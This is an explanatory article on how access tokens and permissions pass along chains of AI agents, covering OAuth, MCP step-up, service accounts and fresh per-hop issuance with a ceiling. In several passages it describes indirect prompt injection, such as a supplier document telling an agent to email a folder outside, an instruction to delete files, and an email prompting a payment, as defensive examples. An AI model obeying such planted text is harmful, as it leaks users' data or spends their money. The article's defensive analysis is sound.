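# Access tokens that start with no permissions and are decided afresh for each agent in a call chain

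## Access tokens and agents that call other agents

An access token is a credential that a program presents with a request to show what it may do. AI agents need tokens to read a company's files, send mail or query a database on someone's behalf, and they need more when they hand parts of a job to other agents. A user starts one agent, that agent calls another, and so on down to the tool or data store that does the work. This sequence is a call chain, and each call in it is a hop.

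One way to decide what each agent in a call chain may do is to start every token with no permissions. Each new token inherits nothing from the calling agent's token and receives only the permissions that a policy grants when the token is issued. Other designs pass permissions down the chain, sometimes adding to them along the way, or give each agent one broad credential that lasts for months. Most of the terms needed to compare these designs are older than AI agents.

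### What is in a token

OAuth is a widely used standard for access tokens on the web, and the Model Context Protocol, a popular way of connecting language models to tools, relies on it. OAuth replaced the practice of giving applications the user's password. Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2026) list the problems with that practice in *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, a draft revision of the standard. The application got far more access than it needed, and the user could not limit how long that access lasted. The user could not revoke one application's access without changing the password, which revoked access for every other application too. A break-in at any one application exposed the password and everything it protected.

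OAuth lets a budgeting app read a customer's bank transactions without the customer's bank password. The customer logs in with the bank's issuer, the service that creates and signs tokens, and approves the app's request. Standards call the issuer an authorization server or security token service. The issuer then gives the app a token, which the app presents to the resource, in this case the server that holds the transactions. A resource is any tool, data store or service that receives a request and checks the token.

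Hardt and colleagues point out that, under this split, the issuer evaluates policy only when it creates a token. If the token itself spells out the permitted access, the resource only has to check that the token is valid, so a careless decision made when issuing the token can stay in force until it expires.

Many access tokens take the form of a JSON Web Token, a short signed list of named fields. Suppose an employee called Maya wants a research agent to look up suppliers in her company's customer database, the CRM. A simplified version of the agent's token could look like this (the notes after the slashes are not part of it):

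```
{
  "iss":   "https://issuer.example.com",  // who created and signed it
  "sub":   "maya@example.com",            // the user it concerns
  "act":   { "sub": "researcher" },       // the agent acting for her
  "aud":   "https://crm.example.com",     // the resource it is valid for
  "scope": "crm.read",                    // what it permits there
  "exp":   1796126700                     // expiry: 12:05 UTC, 1 Dec 2026
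}
```

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes the OAuth standards. Its *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* requires issuer, subject, audience and expiry fields, among others. The issuer's signature covers all the token's fields, so if an agent edits its token's scope, the token fails the resource's signature check.

The scope lists permissions by name. Each resource defines what its own names mean, and a name can be coarse. For example, "files.read" could cover one folder or every file Maya can open.

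The audience is the one recipient for which the token is valid. OAuth does let a client request several recipients at once. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, explains that such a request asks for every requested scope at every requested service. A request for two scopes and two services therefore asks for four combinations, even if the task needs fewer.

Expiry limits how long an outdated access decision stays in effect. If Maya loses her access to the CRM at 12:01, the token above may still open it until 12:05, unless the issuer can notify the CRM sooner. Jones and colleagues give sample tokens that last a minute in one case and an hour in another. Expiry also matters because many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them, so a thief can use a stolen copy until it expires.

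### Acting as the user or for the user

An agent can use Maya's authority while appearing to be Maya, which Jones and colleagues call impersonation, or under its own name, which they call delegation.

Under impersonation, the agent holds a token that identifies only Maya, like the token above without its "act" line. The agent's calls to the CRM therefore look like Maya's own. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, reports that, as a result, logs often show no difference between what a user did and what an agent did in the user's name.

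Under delegation, the token names both parties, so anyone who reads it can see that the researcher is acting on Maya's behalf. An agent can get such a token through token exchange, in which it presents one token to an issuer and receives another for a different recipient or purpose. For delegation, the request includes a token for the user and one for the agent. Jones and colleagues rule out delegation when the request contains only the user's token.

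Delegation makes it possible to treat the agent differently from Maya and to work out afterwards which of them did what. But naming the agent does not narrow its permissions. An issuer can give a properly named agent all of Maya's permissions, and it can give an impersonating agent a token that allows only a single read in the next minute.

In longer chains the "act" fields nest. The outermost field identifies the agent now acting, and each field inside it identifies the previous agent, back to the earliest. This record of the user and agents a request has passed through is called the actor chain. Jones and colleagues require a resource to base its decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as informational. So a resource that follows the standard will not reject a request because it passed through a suspect agent two hops earlier.

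Both the standards and everyday practice still need work. McGuinness (2026) observes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an individual proposal to the IETF, that the "act" field exists but no consistent profile governs its use across different kinds of token. Many organisations are not yet advanced enough for this gap to affect them. According to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are secret strings used by several programs. If five agents share a key, a resource that receives it cannot tell which one is calling.

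### Why agents are harder to authorise than ordinary services

Programs have called other programs for decades, and companies have found workable ways to give them permissions. A payroll service, for example, makes the calls its programmers wrote, so someone can read the code, list the permissions it uses and grant those.

An agent built on a language model chooses its next call at run time, based on what it has read so far. Otsuka and colleagues note that the same model can give different outputs for the same input, so a credential that proves an agent's identity cannot guarantee its behaviour. The user's instructions are often vague too. South contrasts clicking a button, which leaves a clear record of what the user agreed to, with forwarding an email thread and asking the agent to handle it. With the email, the agent has to infer what the user has authorised, and it may be wrong.

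An agent also works in a loop, repeatedly fetching data and tools for the model, which then works with the enlarged context, according to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Some of that material comes from strangers, and a language model can't reliably distinguish text it should obey from text it should only read. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by writing text that the model takes as an instruction. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in a document or web page that the agent fetches. For example, a supplier could add a line to a price list instructing any AI system that reads it to email the rest of the folder to an outside address. An agent might comply, whereas a conventional file server would only store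 the line.

Booth and colleagues ask separately how to prevent prompt injection and how to limit its impact. Tokens mainly help limit the impact. They can't keep a model from being misled by the line in the price list, but an agent with no permission to send mail, and no other way to send data out, cannot send the folder to anyone.

An agent can split a task and pass the pieces to more specialised agents, which may do the same. The user may make the request before anyone knows which agents will work on it. Each added agent needs some authority and may read more text from strangers. South calls this recursive delegation and warns that it creates complex chains of authority with no clear mechanism for narrowing permissions along the way.

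### Older principles

The idea of starting with no permissions comes from operating systems. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for systems that many users share.

"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" credits E. Glaser with suggesting the principle of fail-safe defaults in 1965, which is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Nobody has access until a rule grants it, an approach now called default deny. The principle matters because designers will make mistakes. If a system works by granting permissions, a mistake tends to refuse someone who should have access, and that person complains. A mistake in a system that lists what to forbid tends to let in someone who should be refused, and nobody notices in normal use.

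Least privilege is the rule that every program and user should work with the smallest set of permissions needed to complete the job. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that this limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone has misused a permission. They compare it with the military's "need-to-know" rule.

To apply least privilege, someone has to know what the job requires, as someone does for the payroll service. Booth and colleagues list as an open question how to establish least privilege for agents when nobody can fully predict their actions at deployment. Deciding permissions at each call, rather than once at deployment, should help, because the task is then under way and the issuer can know who is calling whom. But the issuer still has to decide before the agent has opened the file and learned what it needs next.

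Complete mediation, another of the eight principles, is hard to reconcile with tokens of any kind. It requires a system to check every access for authority, and Saltzer and Schroeder advise scepticism towards any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. An access token is such a result, and a short expiry limits how old it can get. Saltzer and Schroeder did not intend the principles as absolute rules, though. They regarded a violation as a symptom of possible trouble and a reason to review the design carefully.

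The remaining idea comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy described it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), calling the story "nearly true". Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates users' code, was in a system directory called SYSX. It collected usage statistics in a file there, so the operators gave it permission to write to files in SYSX. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

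The user had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and it used that right on the user's behalf because it had no way to detect that it shouldn't. This makes the compiler a confused deputy, a program with its own permissions that someone induces to use them for a person who lacks them. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the permission attached to the compiler itself, with no way to indicate which it was relying on for a given write.

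The obvious fixes were inadequate. The compiler could not refuse to write debugging output to SYSX, because some users had legitimate access to that directory. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as unforgeable tickets that prove the holder's right to a particular object. With a capability, the reference that identifies a file is also the permission to use it, so a user who cannot write to the billing file cannot give the compiler a reference for writing to it.

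The compiler's code for writing debugging output was originally correct, and became dangerous only when the operators gave the compiler an extra permission for an unrelated purpose. An agent that behaves acceptably with one set of permissions can likewise become a confused deputy when it gains another, even if the agent itself doesn't change. At Tymshare somebody had to type the file name, but an agent can take the name from a document that no one in the call chain wrote.

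### Maya's supplier report

One example is enough to compare the designs. Maya holds ten permissions at her company: crm.read, crm.write, files.read, files.write, files.delete, mail.read, mail.send, calendar.read, payments.read and payments.create. She asks an agent called the planner for a report on the company's suppliers. The planner calls the researcher to gather the facts, and the researcher calls a file agent to fetch documents. When the report is ready, the planner emails it.

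| Agent | Called by | Work | Permission the work needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Maya | Organises the job and mails the finished report | mail.send |
| Researcher | Planner | Looks up suppliers in the CRM | crm.read |
| File agent | Researcher | Reads the supplier documents | files.read, on one folder |

To keep things simple, Maya's employer owns the agents, the mail service, the CRM and the file store, and one issuer serves them all. The supplier documents are the weak point because outsiders wrote many of them and nobody at the company has vetted that text. What the file agent returns after reading them goes to the researcher and then to the planner, which can send mail.

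## How permissions accumulate along a call chain

Maya's supplier report needs three permissions, one for each agent, but the agents often end up with many more. The planner may forward Maya's token to the agents below it, or a new agent may inherit all of its parent's permissions. An agent may also collect permissions as it works, or use its own account that someone set up with broad access months earlier.

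Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, asks whether a delegation from agent A to agent B carries A's authority, B's authority or neither. Forwarding and inheritance carry A's authority, while a service account uses B's. Tallam points out that a misconfigured chain or an out-of-date permission record can expose data during normal operation, even without an attacker.

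### Forwarding the caller's token

The easiest design for a developer is to have each agent pass on the token it received. Suppose the issuer gives the planner a token with all ten of Maya's permissions. The planner includes the token when it calls the researcher, and the researcher includes it when calling the file agent. Each agent now holds all ten permissions. The file agent only needs to read one folder, but it can also delete Maya's files, send mail as her and create payments.

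Let `P_0` be Maya's permissions, and let `P_1`, `P_2` and `P_3` be those of the planner, the researcher and the file agent. Forwarding copies the set at every hop:

```
P_i = P_(i-1)
```

The set of permissions never grows, so a hundredth agent would hold the same ten as the first. But each agent has at least nine that its work doesn't need, and every hop gives an attacker one more place to steal the token from.

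A forwarded token is useful only if several resources accept it. Its audience would have to include the mail service, the CRM and the file store, or those resources would have to skip the audience check.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) prevents this. In MCP, a client is the program that makes a call and a server is the program that offers tools or data, so an agent in the middle of a chain can be both. MCP's *Authorization* specification of 28 July 2026 forbids servers to accept or pass on any token that is not valid for their own resources. According to the accompanying *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), a server that calls another service acts as a client and uses a separate token from that service's issuer. If Maya's agents were MCP servers, the researcher could not pass the planner's token to the file agent and would need a new token with the file agent as its audience.

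The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons for the ban. When services accept the same token without proper checks, an attacker who breaks into one can use the token at the others. A client that can use its token directly with the service behind a server avoids the server's rate limits and request checks. Logs become unreliable because requests may appear to come from someone other than the server that forwarded them.

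The ban controls where a token can go but does not limit what the replacement token permits. The researcher could obtain a valid new token for the file agent that allows reading, writing and deleting every file Maya can open. MCP also makes authorisation optional, and these rules cover connections over HTTP. Local servers that communicate with a client through standard input and output take their credentials from their environment instead, often from the program that started them.

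### Inheriting the parent's permissions

When one program starts another, the new program normally runs as the same user and gets a copy of the first program's environment variables, where developers often keep keys. For this reason, *Security Best Practices* recommends that clients warn users that local MCP servers run with the client's privileges.

An issuer could likewise give the researcher a new token, put the researcher's name in the "act" field, and copy the scope from the planner's token. The copying formula still applies, so all three agents still hold ten permissions. Separate tokens identify the caller and let the company withdraw the researcher's access without stopping the planner.

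*Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes a framework that represents delegations as relations in a graph. It uses the term "full delegation" when an agent acts for the delegator without constraints. The framework also allows restricted delegations, such as those that expire or can pass through only a fixed number of hops. A limit of two hops would let Maya's permissions reach the planner and the researcher but not the file agent. The researcher would still have all ten permissions, because a depth limit doesn't reduce the number passed at each allowed hop.

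Inheritance can also spread permissions that Maya never had. If an operator gives the planner an extra permission for some other job, each agent the planner later creates also gets it, without anyone deciding that it should. A chain that only forwards Maya's token at least stays within that token's permissions.

An accurate actor chain does not narrow these permissions. *Bounded Agents* (2026) observes that when OAuth's token exchange is used to make a grant, infrastructure does not compute and enforce a reduction in permissions at each hop.

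*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) shows how a check on the chain can miss a change in permissions. The experiment used a healthcare reimbursement system with synthetic data, in which a request passed from a client to a patient agent, a hospital agent and finally an insurance agent. Agents signed their requests, which carried evidence of the original authorisation, including the delegation path. The system rejected 14 of 15 attacks. The other attack added permission to approve reimbursements to the scope that the patient agent passed to the hospital agent. The path check accepted the change because it verified only the sequence of participants and the final destination.

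Donno and colleagues ran that attack against the path check alone. An outsider would also have needed the secret key that protected the authorisation evidence. Every component that created or verified this evidence shared the same key, so the researchers also tested a dishonest hospital agent that had it. The agent raised the maximum payment from €120 to €9,000, recomputed the evidence and signed a new request with its own legitimate key. The request passed the insurance agent's checks on the signature, the evidence and the path. To catch either change, a verifier would have to compare the permissions before and after the hop, using a record that the agent in the middle could not rewrite.

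### Adding permissions as the work proceeds

An agent may discover halfway through a job that it needs something more. MCP handles this with step-up authorisation, in which a client starts with a small token and asks for a larger one after a server refuses a call. The Model Context Protocol (2025) added incremental consent for scopes to its specification in November 2025. Under the July 2026 version, the flow works as follows:

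1. The client makes a call for which its token lacks a scope. The server refuses with HTTP status 403 and the error "insufficient_scope", and lists the scopes that the operation requires.
2. The client forms the union of those scopes and the ones it requested earlier.
3. The client asks the issuer for a new token covering the whole union. The user may have to approve this.
4. The client retries the call with the new token, a few times at most.

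Suppose the file agent is a client of the company's file store and starts with permission to read. One supplier has sent a scanned price list, so the agent saves a text version of it in the folder and later deletes that version to tidy up. If the issuer grants everything the agent requests, the token grows from one permission to three:

| Call | Missing scope | Token after the call |
|---|---|---|
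| Read the price list | None | files.read |
| Save a text version | files.write | files.read, files.write |
| Delete the text version | files.delete | files.read, files.write, files.delete |
| Read the next contract | None | files.read, files.write, files.delete |

If `Q_i` is the set of scopes in the server's refusal, the rule is:

```
P_i = P_(i-1) ∪ Q_i
```

Here `i` counts successive requests from one client, whereas in the copying formula it counted agents along the chain. The planner and the researcher gain no permissions when the file agent steps up.

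Reading the next contract requires only files.read, but by then the token also permits writing and deleting. If the contract contains an injected instruction to empty the folder and the agent obeys, the file store will accept the deletions. If the agent had opened the contract before gaining those permissions, the file store would have refused the deletions, at least until the agent stepped up to get delete permission.

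MCP adopted the union rule because replacing scopes had caused a problem. In *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, Soormally describes a test at WunderGraph, a software company. Its server had one tool for looking up employees and another for updating an employee's mood. The client began with a token for reading. When it called the update tool, the server listed the write scope as missing, and the client replaced the read scope with it instead of adding it. The next token could write but not read, so the next read failed and the client swapped the scopes back. This cycle repeated endlessly, and the browser kept opening for authorisation.

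Under the MCP specification at the time, servers were supposed to prevent this by including the client's existing scopes in each refusal. Soormally objected that a server would then have to inspect what each client already held, and that under an older OAuth rule the server should list only what the requested resource needs. He wanted servers to state what the current operation needs and clients to keep track of the scopes they had accumulated.

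The July 2026 specification divides the work this way "to avoid losing permissions needed for other operations." The Model Context Protocol's *2026 07 28 release candidate* (2026) announcement credits the clarification to SEP-2350, one of six Specification Enhancement Proposals that changed the authorisation rules.

In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) relates the rule to long agent tasks, which may require more privileges as new information becomes available. An agent that lost read permission whenever it gained write permission could hardly finish such a task.

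The loop depends on the client keeping only one token. A client with separate tokens for reading and writing would keep the first when it obtained the second. The file agent could then open a contract with a token that permits only reading, although it could still misuse its other tokens until they expired.

Two details of the MCP rules can make the union larger than the work requires. The client adds new scopes to those it has already requested, including any that the issuer or user refused, so it may ask for those again. *Security Best Practices* also recommends that servers list scopes that commonly go together, to reduce interruptions. A file store following this advice could list both files.write and files.delete when the agent only wanted to save a text version. The step-up flow has no step in which the client gives up scopes it has finished with.

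Even so, stepping up exposes less than requesting every scope at the start. A file agent that doesn't have to delete anything, for example, doesn't need to request files.delete. The server can also log each increase, and the issuer can refuse it. The specification recommends step-up but doesn't require it, and clients may handle a refusal in other appropriate ways. WunderGraph warns in its documentation that some clients may fail to obtain a broader token after a refusal, and lists requesting all the required scopes at the start as one workaround.

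If children inherit their parent's permissions, the permissions an agent gains by stepping up over time can also spread down the call chain. If the file agent starts one child before saving the text version and another after the deletion, the first gets one permission and the second gets three, even if both have the same work to do.

### Acting through a broad service account

A service account is an identity that belongs to a program instead of a person. It usually has standing permissions, which the program holds whether or not a task needs them. If each agent in Maya's chain uses its own service account, the file agent's permissions do not depend on Maya's or the researcher's.

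A service account can be narrow. One that could read only the supplier folder would give the file agent less access than Maya's own files.read does. But operators often want one agent to serve many people and many kinds of task, so they give its account every permission that any of those tasks might need.

Suppose the personnel department also uses the researcher for reports on staff costs, so the researcher's operators have given its account a permission called payroll.read. Neither Maya nor the planner has that permission, but Maya could still ask the researcher, through the planner, to compare spending on suppliers with spending on salaries. The payroll system would check the researcher's account, find the permission and return the figures. A line in a supplier's document could prompt the same lookup without Maya knowing. The researcher would be a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler,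 because of a permission its operators added for an unrelated job.

No agent gained a permission in this example, but Maya's request had access to more than her own permissions allow. If `S_1`, `S_2` and `S_3` are the permissions of the three service accounts, and each agent does whatever its caller asks, her request can use any permission in `S_1 ∪ S_2 ∪ S_3`. Each agent added to the chain can enlarge that union.

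A shared API key directly gives every agent the combined permissions of all the agents. Even the narrowest key that works for all three has to permit mail.send, crm.read and files.read. The file agent could then read a hostile document and mail out the folder's contents without help from another agent.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 89 sources, describes a similar failure involving a finance agent. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, which requires only reading. One email contains text requesting a payment. The first agent passes this request to the finance agent without the read-only limit, and a tool then makes the payment with a valid credential. The payment service can authenticate its caller, but it cannot detect that text in an email prompted the payment.

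The cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft leave the same gap, according to Surapani and colleagues. Customers can restrict an agent's access to tools or services, but the service at the end of the chain receives the agent's identity without the limits the user set.

Service accounts also tend to gain permissions as operators add tools. Surapani and colleagues warn that an agent approved to read calendars may later get access to email or payments without any change to its code, and they recommend a new approval whenever an agent's tools change. Tallam describes the same problem, where operators update an agent's configuration and nobody reviews its permissions. By the time Maya calls the researcher, the researcher's account may include permissions that nobody remembers the reason for.

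### Losing the user's original authorisation

Maya's instructions also set limits that her token does not record. Suppose she asks for a report on current suppliers, based on the shared supplier folder, for her manager. The planner tells the researcher to collect everything the company knows about its suppliers, and the researcher asks the file agent for every document that mentions a supplier. Each agent passes on a plausible version of the task, but the file agent is never told about the folder, the manager or the restriction to current suppliers. If its token allows it, the file agent may open a confidential file about a dispute with a former supplier, and that material may end up in the report.

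Surapani and colleagues describe what they call the transitive delegation problem, in which agents can compress, change or lose some of the context at each hop. The last agent may call a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. The tool can authenticate the call, but the call can no longer be reliably linked to what the user authorised.

They consider it dangerous to pass authority from agent to agent without explicitly narrowing it, though they do not regard passing it on as unsafe in itself. An agent whose subtask is to summarise documents should not inherit permission to change them, and an agent with permission to read one web page should not be able to submit forms. A vague instruction does much less harm when the agent receiving it has few permissions. If the file agent could open only the supplier folder, the researcher's request for every document would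 return only that folder's contents.

South argues that a resource at the end of a chain must be able to cryptographically verify the entire path back to the user. The file store could then confirm that the request came from Maya through the planner and the researcher, but not that she wanted only current suppliers or that the report was for her manager. Surapani and colleagues note that a scope such as files.read does not specify a task's purpose, the relevant documents or the permitted recipients.

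OAuth's Rich Authorization Requests extension can include more detailed, structured limits for a particular transaction. A person or program still has to turn Maya's sentence into those limits before the agents begin to paraphrase it. The early proposals that Surapani and colleagues reviewed have broadly similar requirements: each hop should preserve the chain, narrow the permissions and tie them to a task. But they offer no agreed way to describe a task precisely enough for a machine to enforce and clearly enough for Maya to understand what she is approving.

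## Deciding each token's permissions from nothing

When Maya's planner forwards her token, the file agent gets ten permissions without anyone deciding that it should have them. Under fresh issuance, every token starts with no permissions, and the issuer decides at every hop which ones the agent should have.

### One request, step by step

Suppose the researcher calls the file agent and asks for the supplier documents. The call carries a token that names Maya as the user and the researcher as the agent acting for her. All this token permits is calling the file agent, so the file agent can't open a single document with it. To read the documents, the file agent has to get a token for the file store:

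1. The file agent proves its identity to the issuer, for instance by signing the request with a secret key that only it holds.
2. It presents the token that came with the researcher's call. The issuer checks the signature and expiry, and confirms that the file agent is the token's audience.
3. It names the recipient, which is the file store, and the permission it wants, which is files.read on the supplier folder.
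4. The issuer starts with an empty set of permissions. It searches the policy for rules that match this user, agent, recipient and task, and adds each requested permission that a rule allows.
5. If the set now contains anything, the issuer signs a token with those permissions. The token names Maya as the user, the file agent as the current actor and the file store as the audience. If the set is still empty, the issuer returns an error and no token.

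The researcher's token shows that the file agent is working on a request from Maya. The token's permissions do not affect what the issuer adds in step 4.

Maya works in purchasing, and three rules would be enough for her report:

| User | Agent | Recipient | Task | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone in purchasing | Planner | Mail service | Supplier report | mail.send |
| Anyone in purchasing | Researcher | CRM | Supplier report | crm.read |
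| Anyone in purchasing | File agent | File store | Supplier report | files.read, supplier folder only |

A real policy also needs rules about which agents may call which others. Permission to call an agent gives no direct access to a resource, so the counts below exclude such permissions.

### When no rule matches or the policy service fails

If the file agent asks for files.delete, no rule matches, so the set stays empty and the agent gets no token. If it asks for files.read and files.delete together, the issuer can return a token for reading only. The agent then has to either carry on without deleting anything or report that it can't finish.

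Many issuers ask a separate policy service for the decision, and that service can crash or time out. An issuer that builds permissions up from nothing then has none to put in the token, so it refuses to issue one. If an issuer instead copies the caller's scope and removes whatever the policy forbids, it removes nothing during an outage, and the file agent gets all ten of Maya's permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder make the same argument for fail-safe defaults, but about design mistakes rather than outages.

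Starting from an empty set doesn't guarantee a refusal when the policy service is down, though. A programmer who wants agents to keep working through an outage may add a fallback, such as reusing the last answer or issuing a standard set of permissions. The fallback then determines what agents can do during any outage, including one caused by an attacker.

### Fresh issuance, with and without a ceiling

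Let `Q_i` now be the set of permissions that agent `i` requests, and let `G_i` be the set that policy grants at that moment for this user, agent, recipient and task. Fresh issuance gives the agent the permissions that are in both sets:

```
P_i = Q_i ∩ G_i
```

Unlike the formulas for forwarding and stepping up, this one doesn't contain `P_(i-1)`, the permissions in the earlier token, so permissions can't build up from one token to the next. To save a text version of a scanned price list, the file agent asks for a token that permits only files.write. It can open the next contract with a token that permits only files.read, although it may still hold the writing token until that expires.

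Leaving out `P_(i-1)` also means the caller's permissions no longer limit anything. Tom, a colleague of Maya's, has all her permissions except payments.create. He asks the planner to settle an invoice, and the planner calls a payments agent. A rule written by the finance department lets the payments agent create payments and doesn't mention the user. The issuer follows the procedure correctly and grants payments.create. Tom has made a payment that he has no permission to make, and the payments agent is a confused deputy.

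A ceiling prevents this. Let `U` be a set of permissions that no token in the chain may exceed, such as everything the user holds:

```
P_i = Q_i ∩ G_i ∩ U
```

The proof takes one line. A permission can be in `P_i` only if it is in all three sets, so `P_i` is a subset of `U`. The argument doesn't refer to any earlier token, so it works equally well for the third agent and the hundredth. All the chain's tokens taken together also stay within `U`:

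```
P_1 ∪ P_2 ∪ ... ∪ P_n ⊆ U
```

With separate service accounts, each new agent could give a request access to more. Issuing a fresh token for each agent doesn't prevent this on its own. In Tom's payment, for example, `P_2` is {payments.create}, and `U` doesn't include that permission.

Finance could also have fixed Tom's case by making its rule check the user. If every rule in the policy did that, `G_i` would never go beyond `U` and the ceiling would be redundant. The ceiling is useful because it still works when somebody forgets to include that check in a rule.

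The company has to choose what goes into `U`. If `U` is everything Maya holds, it includes `payments.create`, and only the rules keep that permission away from her agents. If `U` is only what she approved for this report, a careless rule about payments can't give them that permission, but somebody has to ask her for approval. The issuer can look up `U` afresh for each token or record it when the job starts. With a fresh lookup, if Maya loses access to the CRM halfway through, the researcher's next request fails.

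Here is Maya's chain with `U` set to her ten permissions. The agents ask for more than they need, and the policy still contains a rule from the personnel department that lets the researcher read payroll data for anyone.

| Request | Asked for (Q) | Policy grants (G) | Within Maya's ten (U)? | New token permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher to CRM | crm.read, crm.write | crm.read | Yes | crm.read |
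| Researcher to payroll system | payroll.read | payroll.read | No | No token |
| File agent to file store | files.read, files.delete | files.read, supplier folder only | Yes | files.read, supplier folder only |
| Planner to mail service | mail.send | mail.send | Yes | mail.send |

Each agent ends up with one permission. The planner never holds crm.read or files.read, even though the agents below it do. This is possible because the ceiling on each token is Maya's permissions, not the caller's.

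### AWS roles

Amazon Web Services (AWS) is a very large-scale example of fresh issuance without a ceiling. An AWS role is a named set of permissions that a program can take on temporarily by calling AssumeRole, which returns temporary credentials. According to AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity*, the role's own policy determines what the credentials permit. AWS does not evaluate the caller's policies when deciding whether to allow later requests, because the caller "temporarily gives up its original permissions" in exchange for the role's.

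A program that can't delete a file can therefore assume a role that can, as long as the role allows that program to assume it. The program can then use that role's credentials to assume another role, which AWS calls role chaining. AWS's *Methods to assume a role* gives a one-hour maximum for chained credentials, but each role in the chain can still have permissions that the one before it lacked.

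The caller can ask for less than the role offers by attaching a session policy. In AWS's example, a role can list, read, write and delete the files in a storage area named "productionapp". The caller attaches a session policy that allows only listing, reading and writing. The new credentials permit only what both policies allow, so they can't be used to delete files. The role's policy corresponds to `G_i` and the session policy to `Q_i`. A session policy can never add a permission that the role lacks, but a caller that omits it gets all the role's permissions. The storage area's owner can also forbid deletion there for everyone, which overrides any role that allows it.

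AssumeRole does not limit an AI agent to the permissions of the user it acts for, but AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* recommends adding that limit. It also recommends passing the user's identity down the call chain as signed information that each service can check. AWS warns against the shortcut of having the agent assume the user's role, because the agent would then be impersonating the user, with all the user's permissions for the whole session.

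A schedule or an alarm starts some agents, so their `U` can't come from a person. An operator can set a maximum for each agent with an AWS permission boundary, which can cap any role. AWS places permission boundaries and signed user information at the fourth of five maturity levels. Short-lived role credentials with session policies are at the third, so a customer can reach that level by issuing fresh credentials, without a ceiling tied to the user.

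### What the token exchange standard requires

The file agent can make its request through *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, which is also known as RFC 8693. In simplified form, the request looks like this:

```
grant_type:          token-exchange
subject_token:       the token that came with the researcher's call
subject_token_type:  access_token
actor_token:         a token that identifies the file agent
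actor_token_type:    jwt
resource:            https://files.example.com
scope:               files.read
```

The subject token shows whom the request is for, and the actor token shows who will act. The "resource" field gives the recipient's address. A client that knows the recipient only by a logical name can use an "audience" field instead. The recipient, scope, actor token and requested token type are all optional.

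The client normally proves its own identity separately, with a password or key. Jones and colleagues let each issuer decide whether to require this, but warn that without it, anyone with a stolen token could trade it for others.

None of the standard's request fields describes the task. To distinguish a supplier report from a staff-cost report, an issuer has to infer the task from the recipient and scope, or read it from an extra field added to the incoming token.

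Besides the "act" field, the standard defines "may_act", which records who may act for the user. A token for Maya could name the planner in "may_act", and the issuer could then refuse any other agent that tried to use the token to act for her. The field only identifies an agent and can't limit what it may do. It is also awkward when an agent chooses its helpers during the job, because the issuer has to name a helper in the token before the agent has chosen one.

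The standard does not require the new token to be narrower than the old one. Jones and colleagues mention a narrower token as one possibility and suggest using scope and a short lifetime to reduce abuse, but they leave the decision to the issuer's policy. In one of their examples, the client presents a token with the scopes "orders", "profile" and "history", and requests a token for a different service without specifying a scope. The issuer returns a token with the same three scopes, which expires about fifty minutes after the original.

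If the issuer grants a different scope from the one the client requested, it has to state the granted scope in the response. The file agent can therefore tell that it received files.read without files.delete. The exchange normally leaves the old token valid and creates no lasting link between it and the new one, so cancelling Maya's original token doesn't necessarily cancel the tokens that agents obtained with it.

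RFC 8693 therefore allows a product to forward the same scope, narrow it or decide it afresh, so a vendor's claim to support the standard doesn't show which of these its product does.

### Rules for each agent and recipient

Alibaba Cloud and Outshift, a technology incubator at Cisco, have both used token exchange to build systems close to fresh issuance.

Alibaba Cloud's *Agent permission management*, updated in May 2026, describes a product named Agent ID Guard. An administrator writes one set of rules for which applications may call an agent, and another for which services the agent may call. In Alibaba's example, an employee asks a leave assistant how much annual leave he has left. The company's portal calls the assistant with a token whose only scope is "agent.access". The assistant exchanges this for a token that lets it query the HR system. The permission to query HR comes from the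 administrator's rule about the assistant, since the portal's token didn't include it.

The administrator has authorised the assistant for two HR scopes, "user.read" and "user.write", and the assistant can request either or both. It can't get the HR system's administrative scopes. The issuer also refuses an exchange if the incoming token has a different audience, if the program making the request isn't the agent in question, or if a client tries to exchange a token it requested itself.

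A scope such as "user.read" doesn't specify whose records the assistant may read. In the example, the HR system checks which user is in the token and returns only Xiao Wang's data. The issuer's decision would protect his colleagues much less if the HR system skipped that check.

Alibaba makes an exception for language models and third-party services. When a developer adds one to an agent's workflow, Agent ID Guard automatically authorises the agent to use the credential for that model or service. This saves a step, but it means the developer is also granting a permission, perhaps without realising it.

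Outshift separates the model's access from the tools' access. Outshift's *Token Flow* documents CASA, a system with three kinds of token, each valid for five minutes:

- The user's prompt produces a token that proves where the request came from.
- The agent exchanges that token for one that permits calls to the language model.
- After the model has chosen its tools, the agent exchanges the user's token again, this time for one that permits calls to those specific tools.

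The token for the model can't call tools, so an agent has no tool permissions while the model is still deciding what to do. During the last exchange, CASA runs any checks the operator has configured for the chosen tools. If a check fails, the agent gets an error instead of a token, and the log records the tool and the failed check.

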